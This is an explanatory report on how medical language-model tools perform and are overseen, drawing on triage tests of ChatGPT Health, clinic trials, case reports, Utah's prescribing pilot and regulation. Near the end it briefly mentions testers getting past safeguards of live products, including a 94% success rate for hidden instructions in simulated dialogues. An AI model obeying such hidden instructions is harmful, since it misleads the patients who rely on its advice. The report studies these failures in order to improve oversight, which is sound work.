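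*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, and could revise it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and afterwards compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The model's feedback never affected the patient's treatment.

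The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The model's suggestions about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that moved their plans closer to the physician's.

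The results from Kano show that a model can improve the notes without improving the decisions, which weakens the evidence from any study that judges care from notes alone. They do not refute the results from Nairobi, because the health workers in Kano saw more difficult patients than they normally would and knew that their plans would not be used.

### An outside test of ChatGPT Health

Consumer products reach people who have no clinician to check the answers. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature within ChatGPT, on January 7, 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it through its public website two days later and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They logged the underlying model as "gpt-5-mini thinking" for January 9 to 11, so the results do not describe later versions or OpenAI's strongest models.

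The team wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without objective data such as test results and vital signs. They ran each version 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether somebody had played down the symptoms. The prompt demanded one of four levels of urgency and a confidence from 0 to 100%, and told the model to answer even if it would normally ask a question first. For half of the scenarios, three physicians had agreed on a single correct level:

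| Correct advice | Scenarios | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 2 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning that it advised less urgent care than they needed, but this figure comes from only two scenarios. It under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses. It noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It under-triaged early diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32 responses.

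After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team tested four more with classic signs: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Across all six emergencies, it under-triaged the patient in 17% of responses. That figure depends on the choice of scenarios as much as the 52% does, so it is safer to conclude that ChatGPT Health handled obvious emergencies well and one developing emergency very badly.

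The reassuring remark had no clear effect when there was one correct level. In borderline cases, where physicians accepted either of two levels, it made the advice less stable, and the share of responses that shifted to a different level rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. Only 21 of all 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, so the data do not show that the remark reliably made the advice too relaxed.

Stated confidence was a poor indicator of errors, averaging 79.3% for correct advice and 76.1% for incorrect advice. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, that gap corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.61, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), a test of written psychiatric cases, the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of responses, including all 23 in which they underestimated an emergency.

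### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios." According to Medical Economics, the company argued that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. It added that only a limited number of users had access and that it was still improving the model's safety.

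The objection is reasonable, because the prompt prevented the model from asking questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested part of the objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the basic version of each original case. With the original prompt, 17% of the models' responses to the asthma and ketoacidosis cases under-triaged the patient. When the cases were written like patients' messages and the models could answer freely, the figure rose to 50%.

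Natural wording thus did not solve the problem, but the 50% partly reflects how the answers were scored. All of those answers recommended same-day care, which the scale counts as "within 24–48 hours". Many also told the patient to seek emergency care if a further check gave a worrying result. In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a lettered option and in all 25 when it could write freely.

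The format clearly affects the model's performance, but does not always improve it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region, and the models they did test received only one message per case. OpenAI's claim that follow-up questions would prevent these errors therefore remains untested.

### Case reports and tests of safeguards

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) is the best-known report of harm from a chatbot's health advice. It describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet and replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and later had hallucinations. His blood contained about 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the normal upper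 limit.

The doctors documented the poisoning, but they had only the man's account of ChatGPT's part in it. They never saw his conversation, and they inferred from the dates that he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, it mentioned bromide without a specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. This makes his account plausible, but bromide is a sensible answer to a question about cleaning, and nobody knows how he worded his question.

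Reports of benefit have the same weakness. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who found an infant's heart defect after AI Consult checked her work, and who believes she would otherwise have missed it. Neither story yields a rate, because nobody knows how many people asked similar questions without harm, or how many similar defects clinicians missed despite the tool. Doctors and journalists also choose striking cases to publish.

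Tests of a live product can repeat the same case. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked when ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis banner, which directs users to help, for patients with suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses. For one patient who had identified a method, it appeared in all 16 responses when the case included no test results and in none of the 16 when it did. The pattern is too consistent to be chance, but the study used only seven scenarios, so it cannot show how often the banner fails for real users.

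Testers' attacks on live products have a similar limit. They show that a safeguard can fail, but their success rates are based on attempts the testers chose to make, as is the 94% success rate for hidden instructions in simulated dialogues.

### Oversight that does not rely on confidence

If clinicians cannot tell from a model's confidence which answers to check, they can check all of them at first and fewer later. Utah began piloting this approach on October 5, 2026, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review). An AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical medicines, which limits the harm a mistake can do.

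| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

These numbers limit what the reviews can establish. If physicians find no serious error in n independent cases, the highest error rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

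That is about 3% after 100 cases and 0.6% after 500. This may be enough for an acne cream, but it would not be for a drug that could kill a patient, since a 0.6% error rate would mean six serious errors in every 1,000 prescriptions.

The weekly sample is more likely to catch a sudden, common fault than a rare one. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong and a physician checked 20 a week, they would have an 18% chance of seeing an error in any given week. An update to the model could also make the first 500 reviews a poor guide to its later performance.

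### Legal requirements in the EU and the US

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure, to allow human oversight, and to have a plan for monitoring after they go on sale. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as triage of emergency patients, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Separate EU rules have required clinical evidence and monitoring for medical devices since 2021.

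The United States has no general accuracy standard for medical language models. The Food and Drug Administration regulates software that counts as a medical device, and manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians, if they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves.

Agweyu and colleagues report that Kenya's regulator decided AI Consult was outside its remit. A tool can therefore influence thousands of consultations without counting as a device.

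### Missing records

*Nature Medicine*'s editors asked Ramaswamy and colleagues to add any available data on real-world use of ChatGPT Health, but the researchers replied that they had none. Without such data, outsiders cannot tell how often the product asks a question, declines to answer or refers a user to a doctor, or whether the users it refers need one.

Confirmed errors are also scarce, because confirming one requires the patient's eventual diagnosis. Voluntary reports do not make up for this shortage. Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports for nearly 40,000 visits, but physicians who read a sample of the notes found treatment errors in about half of the notes they read. Most of those errors probably did little harm, but some may have been near misses that nobody reported.

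Penda's logs come closest to what is needed because they record each alert and whether the clinician then changed the plan. But Penda did not at first record whether clinicians had acknowledged an alert, so nobody knows whether the infant's clinician saw the advice to give oxygen. A fuller log would also include the model's confidence and the patient's later diagnosis. Reviewers would need to check a random sample of visits that raised no alert or complaint.
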